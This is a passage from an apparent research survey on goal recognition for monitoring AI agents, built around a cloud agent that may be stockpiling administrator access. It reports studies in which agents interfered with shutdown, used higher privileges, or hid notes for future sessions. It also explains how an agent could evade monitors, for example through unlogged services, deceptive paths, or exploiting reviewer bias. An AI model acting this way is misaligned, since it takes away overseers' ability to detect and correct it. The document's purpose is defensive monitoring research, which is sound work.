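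Real actions can also have more than one outcome. Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* that most existing approaches assume each action has only one. In their example, a car may get a flat tire on the way to its destination, so the driver needs a policy that covers both cases instead of a single sequence of actions. The cloud agent also needs such a policy, because the company may refuse its request. Planning for uncertain outcomes is even harder, and provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

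### A time budget

Suppose the company has 1,000 candidate goals and uses Ramírez and Geffner's method, with two planner calls per goal and one second per call. The recognizer then needs 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, after every action, and more than two days for a run of 100 actions. If the agent acts every ten seconds, it can finish stockpiling before the recognizer has checked 25 of the goals against the first action.

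The one second per call is a guess. In Meneguzzi and colleagues' tests, the planner-based method took about 0.02 seconds per call, which would cut the 33 minutes to about 36 seconds. In the intrusion problems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, the cost comparison took 330 seconds per step for 20 goals, or about 8 seconds per call. At that speed, 1,000 goals would take more than four hours per step.

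There are several ways to reduce the time, assuming one second per call:

| Approach | Planner calls per action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All goals, one call at a time | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| All goals, on 200 processors | 2,000 | 10 seconds |
| Ten goals with the best landmark scores | 20 | 20 seconds |
| Standing administrator access only | 2 | 2 seconds |

More processors preserve the accuracy of the full method but cost more. The landmark shortlist takes little computation, but it may drop the true goal early in the run, when landmarks are least reliable. Keeping "stockpile" on it permanently would add two calls. The company could also halve the work by comparing each observed plan with the optimal plan of any kind, as Meneguzzi and colleagues do. That plan doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so the company could compute it before the run starts.

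The company can also give the recognizer more time by delaying certain actions. If a person normally takes an hour to approve a credential request, the recognizer can check all 1,000 goals before anyone grants it. This works only for a few important actions, because an agent that waited 33 minutes before every command would be too slow to be useful. Once the agent has the credential, it can create a second administrator account in seconds, so the company would have to hold that action for review too.

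## Recognition from incomplete records

A company can hold an action for review only if its systems notice the action in the first place. The log of an agent's run may fall short in several ways:

- An action is missing. The agent creates a second administrator account, but the log has no entry for it.
- An entry is false or garbled. The log shows an action that never happened, or it records a request for a read-only credential as a request for an administrator credential.
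- A fact is hidden. The log shows that the agent opened a file, but not that the file contained a password.

Most planning methods can work out the current state from the actions so far, so they don't need to be given facts about it directly. They can't do this reliably when an action can have more than one result. For example, if a log records requests but not replies, it doesn't show whether an agent that requested a credential now holds it. In 2011, Ramírez and Geffner used a model that assigns probabilities to the possible states, which also helps with missing and false entries. But this can take so much computation that *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (Rabkina and colleagues, 2022) left it out of its comparison of recognizers.

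### Random gaps and unfinished plans

Benchmarks usually delete actions at random from a finished plan, so even a sparse record often includes a late action that a company watching a live run wouldn't have seen yet.

If an agent carries out all four actions of "stockpile", any of the last three would distinguish the plan from "migrate". A random 30 percent record, which keeps each action with probability 0.3, includes at least one of those three with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. A record of the first 30 percent of the plan contains roughly the credential request alone, so its chance of including one of them is 0.

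In the blocks example from Pereira and colleagues, a robot spells RED in six actions, and the first four would be just as useful for spelling BED. The last action, which puts R on E, identifies RED by itself. A record with only that action has an observability of 17 percent, yet it is more informative than a record of the first four.

Tests with random deletions are more useful to a company investigating a past run from a damaged log than to one that wants an early alarm.

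### Language models as recognizers

Gusmão and colleagues used records with random gaps to test whether language models can recognize goals without being trained for the task. Each prompt gave the possible actions, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to score every goal, name the goals that tied for the highest score and explain its answer.

The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks, working out what a student is doing on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with cranes. The goal lists averaged about 14 goals. The researchers also ran a landmark method, which ranks goals by the share of their landmarks that the agent has achieved. The table shows how often the true goal was among the top-scoring goals.

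| Actions visible | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, beat GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's best model. On the container problems, GPT-5.4 found the true goal only 54 percent of the time even when given every action, compared with 93 percent for both GPT-OSS and the landmark method. GPT-5.4 may have done worse because it reasoned much less. It wrote only about 1,200 tokens per problem, while GPT-OSS wrote about 7,000 to 11,000.

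GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues think it relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely and failed to use the new evidence. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no answer.

OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so a company could probably do better now. The researchers also ran each problem only once, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

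Speed could be a problem for live monitoring. GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds and cost about two cents per problem, and GPT-OSS took around two minutes on the researchers' own machine. The landmark method took about three seconds.

### Accuracy, precision and spread

With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS looks much better than the landmark method, but only on some measures. *Accuracy* counts an answer as correct if it includes the true goal, however many other goals it includes. *Spread* is the average number of goals in an answer. *Precision* scores an answer as 1 divided by the number of goals in it if it includes the true goal, and 0 otherwise. Average precision is therefore the chance of being right when picking one of the returned goals at random.

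With a list of 15 possible goals, a recognizer that always returned all 15 would have an accuracy of 100 percent and a precision of 6.7 percent. One that returned five goals at random would have an accuracy of 33 percent and the same precision.

The next table gives all three measures for records with 10 percent of the actions. It also shows the accuracy expected from random answers of the same size, allowing for the different lengths of the goal lists in the four domains.

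| Recognizer | Spread | Accuracy | Accuracy of random answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.3 | 45% | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 67% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 47% | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 44% | 32% | 16% |

GPT-OSS beats chance by a wide margin, but much of its lead in accuracy comes from returning about five tied goals. The landmark method would be better for naming a single goal.

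Spread also explains why GPT-5.4 became less accurate when the visible share rose from 10 to 30 percent. It returned an average of 2.0 goals instead of 4.6, so it missed the true goal more often. Its precision, however, rose from 15 to 22 percent.

A landmark recognizer can also become more accurate but less specific by returning goals that score slightly below the top. On the block-stacking problems with a tenth of the actions visible, a recognizer using Pereira and colleagues' goal-completion score was 40 percent accurate when it returned only the top-scoring goals. Returning every goal within 10 percentage points of the top raised its accuracy to 59 percent, with an average of 4.6 goals returned. A margin of 20 points raised it to 86 percent, with an average of 8.9 goals. On the same problems, GPT-OSS was 63 percent accurate and returned an average of 6.6 goals.

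Answers that list many possible plans would give a company too many false alarms. If "stockpile" appeared in the answer for a third of harmless runs, nearly all the alarms would be false, as they would be if any administrator access set off an alarm.

### Mistakes in the models' explanations

Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations for some of the block problems. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case, it scored all the goals equally on the grounds that none of them mentioned the block that had just moved, although several did.

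Other mistakes came from gaps in the records. In one record, the robot picks up block E and then block C, which is impossible unless it put E down in between. Qwen called the sequence invalid and stopped. GPT-OSS once gave all 21 goals the same score after a similar conflict, though in another problem it identified the conflict and continued. GPT-5.4 generally handled such gaps better. The prompt never mentioned that actions might be missing, so a company could perhaps avoid some of these failures by explaining in the prompt how its log works.

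The models also had trouble telling whether the agent had finished. GPT-5.4 was given a complete four-action plan that built a tower of three blocks, which was one of the listed goals. It chose a taller tower instead, inferring that the robot was still building. GPT-OSS made the opposite mistake and treated a temporary arrangement as the final one. This problem would remain even with a complete log, because the log wouldn't show whether the agent was about to stop.

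The order of the goal list mattered too. All the models seemed to give less weight to goals in the middle, and GPT-4o tended to favor the first. A company could shuffle the list and ask the model several times, so that "stockpile" isn't always in the same position.

These explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers, because the prompt asked for the scores first and the explanation afterward.

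### False and garbled entries

Apart from gaps, the records in that study were accurate. False entries can do more damage than gaps. The cost-difference method looks for a plan that includes every recorded action. As Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016) point out in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, a false entry can make that plan much longer than the agent's real one, or make such a plan impossible. The method then assigns the true goal a lower probability, sometimes 0.

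Pereira and colleagues tested recognition methods by adding two random false actions to each record. On problems where an agent carries keys through a grid of locked rooms, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method was 93 percent accurate when the record was complete and had no false actions. On a similar set with the two false actions added, its accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the landmark methods stayed at 100 percent. But in the intrusion-detection problems, all these methods still found the true goal every time if the record included every real action. The cloud account is probably more like intrusion detection, since an agent there can usually take a useless action without blocking its own plan.

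Sohrabi and colleagues' solution is to let the planner ignore entries at a price. It gives each plan a total of

V = cost of the plan + b₁ · M + b₂ · N

where M is the number of observable facts that the plan would produce but the record lacks, and N is the number of entries that the plan can't explain. The weights b₁ and b₂ express how much the company trusts its log. The planner generates many plans, and those with lower totals get higher probabilities. A goal's probability is the sum over its plans.

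In one example, an agent on a grid is heading for A, but the cost-difference method gives B a probability of 65 percent because the observed cells lie on a shortest path to B. An agent on that path would also have passed through many cells that aren't in the record. Counting their absence as evidence against B makes A more likely.

This penalty suits a finished run better than a live one, because in a live run every action the agent has yet to take also counts as missing. Suppose the cloud agent has only requested its credential, each action produces one observable fact, and both weights are 1. "Stockpile" totals 4 + 3 = 7, and "migrate" totals 5 + 4 = 9. Without the penalty, the totals would be 4 and 5. The penalty doubles the advantage of "stockpile" from 1 to 2 only because "migrate" has more steps left. A company could avoid this by counting as missing only the facts that should have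 appeared by now.

In the original experiments, the method improved goal recognition in most domains when the records were unreliable, but it may be too slow for larger problems. Pereira and colleagues' own version, which generated 1,000 plans per problem, exceeded their 20-minute limit in every domain except the simple campus one. A later paper, *Robust Neurosymbolic Goal and Plan Recognition*, combines a model of the actions with machine learning. The combination did better than either alone on problems with both false entries and few visible actions.

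### Strict and flexible matching

Rabkina and colleagues compared three recognizers that match logs to known plans in different ways:

- PANDA-Rec, the 2018 recognizer by Höller and colleagues, accepts a goal only if the log exactly matches the beginning of a plan for it.
- Elexir-MCTS treats the log as a sentence to parse. Some of its rules need only a short stretch of the plan, so it can survive a few gaps.
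- RAGeR looks for the stored task whose steps most resemble part of the log, replaces those steps with the task, and repeats this until it reaches a goal.

The experiment used logs of an agent trying to obtain one of several foods in the video game Minecraft, with some of the actions deleted at random. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means no errors.

| Actions deleted | PANDA-Rec | Elexir-MCTS | RAGeR |
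|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

RAGeR even improved slightly when actions were deleted from the records. The researchers think this is because most of the deleted actions were common ones that fit many goals, so the remaining actions were more informative.

However, flexible matching can do worse than other methods when logs are complete. On complete logs from the Monroe disaster-relief benchmark, RAGeR scored 0.41, compared with 0.92 for Elexir-MCTS and 0.88 for PANDA-Rec. With a quarter of the actions deleted, RAGeR stayed at 0.41 and the other two fell below 0.3. A company would therefore need to know how reliable its logs are before choosing between these methods.

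Garbled entries were worse for the strict methods, which cannot use an action whose object is of the wrong type. Elexir-MCTS and PANDA-Rec scored almost 0 when the researchers replaced a quarter of the objects in the Monroe logs with random ones. In the cloud account's log, a comparable error would be recording the creation of an administrator account as the creation of a machine.

Some entries in a record are incomplete but still useful. *Partial-Order, Partially-Seen Observations of Fluents or Actions for Plan Recognition as Planning* (Nelson and Cardona-Rivera, 2020) gives the example of a museum break-in. A camera films the culprit taking either cash or the key to a chest from a drawer, then running into a back room that has no camera. Later the chest is found open and empty. The paper's method can use the observation that the culprit took cash or the key, even though it doesn't settle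 which, and the fact that the chest was emptied, even though the time is unknown.

The tests used records with half of the actions removed and some of the rest incomplete or out of order. Where discarding the incomplete entries left room for improvement, using them cut the average number of remaining goals from 3.9 to 2.5. Using them usually took longer than discarding them, sometimes several times as long.

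The table summarizes how the main methods cope with missing and false entries.

| Method | Missing actions | False entries |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest cover | Tolerates them | May add a plan to explain them |
| Pending set | Treats them as actions not yet taken | May treat them as stray actions |
| PANDA-Rec | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Cost difference | Tolerates them | May rule out the true goal |
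| Landmarks | Infers some from later actions | May count landmarks that the agent hasn't achieved |
| Sohrabi and colleagues | Applies a penalty | Applies a penalty |
| RAGeR | Tolerates them | Loses some accuracy |

### When one subsystem is never logged

Deleting actions at random leaves every kind of action visible in at least some records. The gaps in a company's records are probably more systematic. For example, its systems might log every new machine but no changes to accounts.

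In that case, the second administrator account would never appear. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* (2016) adapts worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) to unlogged actions by counting the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal. On the cloud account, the wcd rises from 1 to 2, because an agent can request the credential and create the second account with only the request logged. If the log also left out new machines, the agent could finish all four actions of "stockpile" with only the request on record.

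The company could make this worse by overestimating how much the log records. Suppose it believes that the log records 95 percent of new accounts, and that a stockpiling agent would have created one by now. A missing entry then seems 20 times as likely if the agent isn't stockpiling, so the estimated probability of stockpiling falls from 3 percent to 0.15 percent. But if the log never records new accounts, there would be no entry either way, and the probability should stay at 3 percent.

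Sohrabi and colleagues' method can allow for gaps in the records, but only those the company knows about. It penalizes a missing fact only if that fact is on a list of observable ones, so if the company knows that account changes aren't recorded, it can remove them from the list.

A recognizer can also infer some missing actions from later ones. If the log shows the agent starting a spare machine, the agent must already have had administrator access. But no later step in "stockpile" depends on the second account, so the recognizer can't infer that account from the rest of the log.

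In one test in the Minecraft experiments, Rabkina and colleagues replaced the specific targets of moving and looking with general locations, since an outside observer might not know which chicken an agent was walking toward. RAGeR's score fell from 0.81 to 0.65, a larger drop than when they replaced 75 percent of all objects at random. Its score for the goal of obtaining bread fell from 0.78 to 0.04 because it confused bread with potatoes. The other two recognizers did as well as before. A method that handles random errors well may therefore still fail when the log always lacks the same detail.

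The company could partly fill the gap by checking results instead of actions. An hourly list of all administrator accounts would show the second account even if the log had missed its creation. The methods of Sohrabi and colleagues and of Nelson and Cardona-Rivera can use such facts as observations. However, an agent can finish "stockpile" in much less than an hour, and the list wouldn't show an account created and deleted between two checks. An agent that knew which services went unlogged could also choose a route through them.

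## Recognition of agents that hide their goals

A recognizer can infer the wrong goal even from a complete log if the agent chooses its actions to hide its goal. Most recognizers are designed for a keyhole setting, where the agent is unaware of being observed or indifferent to it, and for agents that prefer efficient plans. They therefore treat an action as evidence for whichever goal it serves most efficiently. An agent willing to follow a less efficient plan can act in ways that fit another goal better than its own.

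Deception makes the recognizer's likelihoods wrong. Suppose the recognizer treats a detour as ten times as likely from a migrating agent as from a stockpiling one, but a deceptive stockpiling agent takes the detour as often as a migrating agent does. After the detour, the recognizer would lower the probability of stockpiling from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, when it should stay at 3 percent.

### Showing a false goal or concealing the true one

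*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) borrows two terms from the study of military deception. *Simulation*, or showing something false, occurs when the recognizer gives some wrong goal a higher probability than the true one. *Dissimulation*, or hiding something real, occurs when the recognizer gives some wrong goal a probability at least as high as the true one. Simulation therefore always involves dissimulation, but if the true goal ties with another as the most probable, only dissimulation occurs.

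Simulation would send the company's investigators to the wrong place, while dissimulation alone would leave them unsure where to look. In practice the two are hard to separate. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021), an article about lessons from stage magic, gives the example of hiding coins in a jar, which implies that there is no money in the house. Similarly, an agent that conceals its stockpiling will seem to be writing a report, because that is what agents on the account nearly always do.

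These definitions compare probabilities and don't mention intent, so an honest agent's actions can count as deceptive too.

### The last deceptive point

The *last deceptive point* of a path is the last step at which the true goal is not the recognizer's single most probable goal. Every path in Masters and Sardina's setting has such a point, because all goals start out equally likely. At the end of the path, the recognizer sees the agent arrive and stay, and so knows the true goal.

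How late the point can come depends on where the goals lie. Let a be the cost of getting from the start to the true goal, b the cost of getting from the start to another goal, and c the cost of getting from one goal to the other. The recognizer compares the remaining cost of reaching each goal with the cost from the start. On the shortest route between the two goals, they tie at a distance x from the true goal, where

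x − a = (c − x) − b, so x = (a + c − b) / 2

For every other goal, Masters and Sardina calculate how close the agent must be to its true goal before the true goal ranks above that other goal. They take the smallest of these distances. Once the agent is closer than that, the recognizer always ranks the true goal first. If there are two goals, each 10 steps from the start and 6 steps from each other, the recognizer may be wrong until the agent has 3 steps to go.

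If the true goal lies on a shortest route to the other goal, then b = a + c and x is 0. The agent can reach its true goal before that goal looks more likely than the other, and only stopping there reveals it. This is a serious problem for recognizing power-seeking, because an instrumental sub-goal such as administrator access often lies on the way to a permitted goal.

Masters and Sardina measure how late the point comes by how much of the journey remains rather than by the number of steps taken, because an agent could otherwise make its path look more deceptive by walking in circles. The remaining distance also matters for an alarm, since it determines how much time the company has to intervene.

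The result assumes that the recognizer knows the map and the possible goals, sees every step, and is naive, meaning it never suspects deception. Masters and Sardina consider naivety reasonable for a first encounter with an agent, but not after several.

It also assumes equal priors, which matters a lot on the cloud account. Suppose an agent takes the four shortest steps of "stockpile" and makes no attempt to hide anything. The cost-difference formula gives these results:

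| Recognizer's assumptions | When "stockpile" becomes the most probable goal |
|---|---|
| Equal priors, β = 1 | After the credential request |
| Priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, β = 3 | After the second administrator account |
| Priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, β = 1 | Never (it finishes at about 20%) |

In the last row, every step of an undisguised plan counts as deceptive. "Stockpile" might never become the most probable goal, so a company needs to set its alarm to go off at a much lower probability.

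### What carries over from maps to computers

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues) notes that most research on deceptive planning concerns paths and motion, and extends it to planning in general. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardiña, 2019) also discusses when its results for maps apply to other planning problems. The mathematics only needs states, actions and costs, which the cloud account has, but several of the limits on deception are weaker there.

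Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, point out that a moving agent has to spend time and energy on a misleading route, whereas sending false signals on a computer takes little of either. An agent on the cloud account could write a misleading explanation in seconds.

An AI agent may also never visibly stop. When a vehicle on a map parks at a building, it reveals its destination, and that final observation guarantees the recognizer a correct answer. An agent with standing administrator access can go back to writing reports, in which case the recognizer never gets such an observation.

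An agent that hides its goal must still take the steps that the goal requires. A stockpiling agent, for example, has to gain administrator access at some point and keep it. If permitted work rarely includes these required steps, called landmarks, and the log records them, they are better evidence of the goal than the surrounding actions, which the agent is free to choose.

Redesigning the account to separate the plans would help with this, but Masters and Sardina note that making goals easier to distinguish can also make simulation easier, because an agent can point clearly to a false goal sooner. If the company introduced a narrow permission for migration, a request for it would be strong evidence of "migrate", and the recognizer would be more confident in the wrong answer if the agent was only pretending to migrate.

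### How much accuracy recognizers lose

Masters and Sardina tested their ideas on 50 routes through video-game maps, each with four possible destinations. The table shows how often the true destination was not rated the most likely. The percentages along the top refer to the part of the path before the agent came so close to its goal that deception was impossible.

| Type of path | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
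|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shortest path | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Cheapest fully deceptive path | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Deception made a fairly small difference early on because the recognizer was usually wrong about honest agents too. It made a much larger difference near the end, when a recognizer would normally be reliable. The fully deceptive paths were only about 15 percent longer than the shortest ones.

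*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested agents that learned from rewards. Each path's score was the probability of the leading wrong goal minus the probability of the true goal, averaged over the path. With a naive recognizer, the average score was −0.24 for honest agents and −0.16, −0.13 and −0.009 for three types of deceptive agent, so the recognizer rated the most deceptive type's true goal only about as likely as the leading wrong one. The recognizer still did better as it saw more of the path, and some of the deceptive paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

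Liu and colleagues also showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, the participants' accuracy was close to chance. They were less accurate overall than the naive recognizer, even with honest agents. Early in the path, they tended to favor a wrong destination for honest agents, presumably because they suspected a trick. With deceptive agents, they still favored wrong destinations after three quarters of the path, by which point the naive recognizer had usually stopped making this error.

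A warning therefore didn't make people good at this task. The study was limited to maps, and participants earned four dollars however well they did. A professional reviewer with more at stake might do better. But Masters and colleagues point out in their article on magic that magicians fool even audiences that expect a trick.

*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) reports a study of 320 people in which paths designed to suggest a false destination produced ten times as many wrong guesses as shortest paths.

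Observers can regain some accuracy with experience. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that observers who learned the true goal after each run became able to recognize goals hidden by fixed patterns of deception, but were much less successful against an agent that kept adapting. A company would often not know the agent's true goal in its own past runs.

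### Measuring how irrational a path looks

A recognizer can at least notice when its assumptions are failing. The 2019 formula from Masters and Sardina, which grows less confident as an agent looks less efficient, does this with a *rationality measure*:

R = the highest value, over all listed goals, of (cheapest cost of the goal) / (cheapest cost that includes the observed actions)

R is 1 if the actions fit an optimal plan for any listed goal, and it falls only when they are wasteful for every goal. Each goal's probability is then proportional to exp(−β · Δ), multiplied by its prior if the priors are unequal, where Δ is the cost difference described earlier and β = R^γ. The constant γ sets how quickly confidence falls as R decreases, and was 2 in the paper's examples.

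The new formula corrects a strange property of the original cost-difference formula, which raises the probability of the leading goal when an agent wastes effort that would be equally wasted for any goal. In one example, an agent heads for a goal and then walks in loops. With β fixed at 0.1, the original formula raises the probability of that goal from 42 to 48 percent by the agent's tenth visit to the same place. The new formula lowers it from 98 to 34 percent, close to an even split among three goals.

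In another example, an agent zigzags between goals A, B and C. The table shows the leading goal at four points along its path.

| Point on the path | Original formula, β = 1 | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heading straight for A | A, 97% | A, 98% |
| After turning away | C, 98% | C, 63% |
| After turning back | A, 99.5% | A, 60% |
| At the end | C, 61% | C, 36% |

The new formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the original, so it doesn't reveal a deceptive agent's goal. It only keeps the recognizer from assigning high confidence to a wrong answer. Masters and Sardina suggest that low confidence could indicate deception, and that a very low R could be a reason for people to watch the agent more closely in future.

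### Is inefficiency a warning sign?

Deception usually makes an agent less efficient, but inefficiency alone is a poor reason to raise an alarm, as the cloud account example shows. The table gives R after each action of three runs. In the careless report run, the agent first requests credentials it doesn't need, then takes the usual three steps.

| Run | 1st action | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
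| Stockpiling, on the goal list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stockpiling, missing from the list | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Careless report | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An efficient stockpiling agent never looks irrational if its goal is on the list of possible goals. If its goal isn't on the list, the agent looks exactly like a careless report writer until its third action, and by then it already has lasting access.

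An alarm based on R would therefore have the same problem as one that counts wasted actions. Suppose 1 percent of runs involve unlisted stockpiling, and the alarm goes off whenever R is below 0.9 after two actions. Because careless report runs would also trigger it, only about 4 percent of the alarms would come from unlisted stockpiling.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss subtle deception. One needless action makes a three-action report 33 percent longer, whereas the fully deceptive paths on the game maps were only 15 percent longer than necessary. Inefficiency could expose an agent that takes four times as long as it should, but the cause might still be confusion. Masters and Sardina list several reasons an agent might look irrational, including deception, drunkenness and costs that the observer didn't anticipate.

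Inefficiency doesn't always hide a goal. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments in which people often recognized the goal of very inefficient movements quickly and correctly, but took longer to recognize the goal of efficient ones.

The company can avoid judging intent by using worst-case distinctiveness. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* extends this measure to agents that waste steps deliberately or naively, so the earlier figure of three shared steps for one wasted action holds in both cases.

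### Planning for deception

Setting β close to 0 could also protect a recognizer from deception, because it would then expect almost any behavior. Savas and colleagues show that an agent's path can't mislead such an observer, but the observer also learns nothing from it.

Rostobaya and colleagues find a better compromise by treating the problem as a game. An attacker heads for one of two known goals, and at each step a defender commits resources to protecting one of them. The defender favors the more likely goal only to the extent that the last move brought the attacker closer to it than ever before, so it doesn't respond more when the attacker backs away and approaches again. If the more likely goal is the real one, then however the attacker moves, the defender will on average commit at least as many resources there as the length of the shortest route.

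In their worked example, one goal has a probability of 60 percent and the other 40 percent. This defender puts an average of 11.4 units on the true goal, compared with 11 for a defender that forms naive beliefs and acts on them. But the small overall gain hides a large difference between the goals:

| Defender | Likelier goal is true | Less likely goal is true | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
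| Plans for deception | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Naive | 8.3 | 15 | 11.0 |

Planning for deception greatly improves protection against missing the more likely goal but weakens it for the other. Stockpiling is the less likely goal, so the company would be less protected against missing the goal it most needs to detect, unless it also weighted the goals by the harm of missing them. If it considered missing stockpiling 200 times as harmful as missing a harmless goal, stockpiling would get the stronger protection despite its prior of 1 percent.

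### Modeling what an observer would believe

People will probably review many of the alarms, and they can be misled in ways that a program can't. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) models this with a recognizer designed to predict which goal a fallible observer would think the agent has, even if the observer is wrong.

The model represents confirmation bias by using the observer's last conclusion as the next prior and by raising β when the agent moves toward the goal the observer already expects. Because the cost difference covers the whole remembered path, reusing the last conclusion counts early observations again at every step. This would be a mistake in an ordinary recognizer, but here it imitates a person who clings to a first impression. The observer's attention is also limited. When several things happen at once, the observer remembers only the one that is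 most striking and best fits a known goal. Memories also fade, and an observer who has forgotten where the agent started may misjudge where it is going.

In one example, an agent zigzags toward three possible goals and reaches the second. By then, an ordinary recognizer ranks the true goal first, at 49 percent. The model of a biased observer still gives 96 percent to the third goal, which the agent had approached first. The guarantee that the true goal eventually ranks first therefore doesn't hold for people who reason this way.

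Masters and colleagues developed the model to help plan deception, and they didn't test whether a company could use it to check its own review process. A company might do so by running both an ordinary recognizer and the model of a biased observer on each log. If the two disagree, a reviewer who reads the log quickly from top to bottom is likely to get the wrong answer, so the company could give it to someone who hasn't yet formed an opinion about the run.

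## Early warning from the action logs of language-model agents

Most of the recognizers described so far read tidy lists of actions, such as the moves of a robot stacking blocks. The log of a language-model agent is messier. Each step usually contains a tool call, which names a program and the settings the agent chose for it, and a result, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The log also contains the agent's messages to its user, and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Some AI companies release only a summary or an encrypted version of that reasoning.

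Tool calls and their results show what the agent did and what it learned. Its messages and written reasoning may show why it did so, but an agent can leave things out or write something false.

### How often agents take shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measures how often agents gain resources, resist shutdown or take similar shortcuts when doing so would help with ordinary work. It introduces seven tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut.

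| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a team's cloud budget from running out | Scale down services, request an extension | Take another team's credits |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account, request more quota | Use an account with higher privileges |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Export the results, request an extension | Disable the shutdown controls |
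| Finish an analysis before a machine shuts down | Submit it with the official tool | Interfere with the shutdown |
| Continue a software rollout | Pause for maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Get a ledger through an audit | Reconcile the accounts | Move funds into a restricted reserve |
| Resolve support tickets | Leave notes in the approved queue | Hide notes for future sessions |

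The agents worked in a command-line environment containing policies, logs and tools. The prompt described the task but didn't mention the shortcut. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the state of the environment to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. After two corrections by hand, the total was 86 runs with the shortcut taken, or 5.1 percent.

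The next table gives the count for each condition. The researchers published some of these figures only as differences in percentage points, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| Critical task, with existential stakes | 3 |
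| Vague policy | 14 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits it, but it doesn't help with the task | 1 |
| Policy forbids it, and the official route is blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, while telling the agent that the task was critical had none. When the policy permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. The agents seem to have taken shortcuts largely because the shortcuts worked, as one would expect from Carlsmith's conditions. When the official route is blocked, an agent's best permitted option is to leave the task unfinished, which makes breaking the rules look better.

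The 5.1 percent isn't a rate of power-seeking. In 18 of the 86 runs, the policy permitted the shortcut, and some shortcuts, such as overriding a maintenance window to finish a rollout, have little to do with gaining resources. The tasks also presented tempting shortcuts more often than ordinary work would. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that treating their results as estimates of risk in real use could be misleading.

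Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compare their study with one by Hopman and colleagues from March 2026, which also found low rates in realistic settings. Its rates rose sharply when the prompt encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Hopman and colleagues counted covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, whereas Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also counted shortcuts that the agent took openly.

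### What the logs showed beforehand

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had three language models review the logs of the 86 cases, without the written reasoning. The review supported classifying 83 of them as shortcuts that served the task. In 74 of the 83, the agent tried the official route first. In 69, it opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limit before taking the shortcut.

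Both steps came early enough to be useful, but their value as warning signs also depends on how often they appear in runs where the agent keeps to the rules. The published figures allow a fairly good estimate for the official route. In the seven conditions where that route was open, agents completed the task that way in 1,407 of 1,470 runs. Even if every shortcut run in those conditions were among the 1,407, at least 95 percent of the compliant runs would have used the official route. The share among the shortcut runs was 89 percent, so trying the official route is, if anything, slight evidence that the agent will comply.

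There is no published figure for how often compliant agents opened the policy. If half of them did, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.7, and seeing an agent open the policy would raise the probability of a shortcut from 5.1 to 8 percent. If 83 percent did, as in the shortcut runs, the probability would not change. The true share may well be above 83 percent, because a careful agent has a good reason to read the policy.

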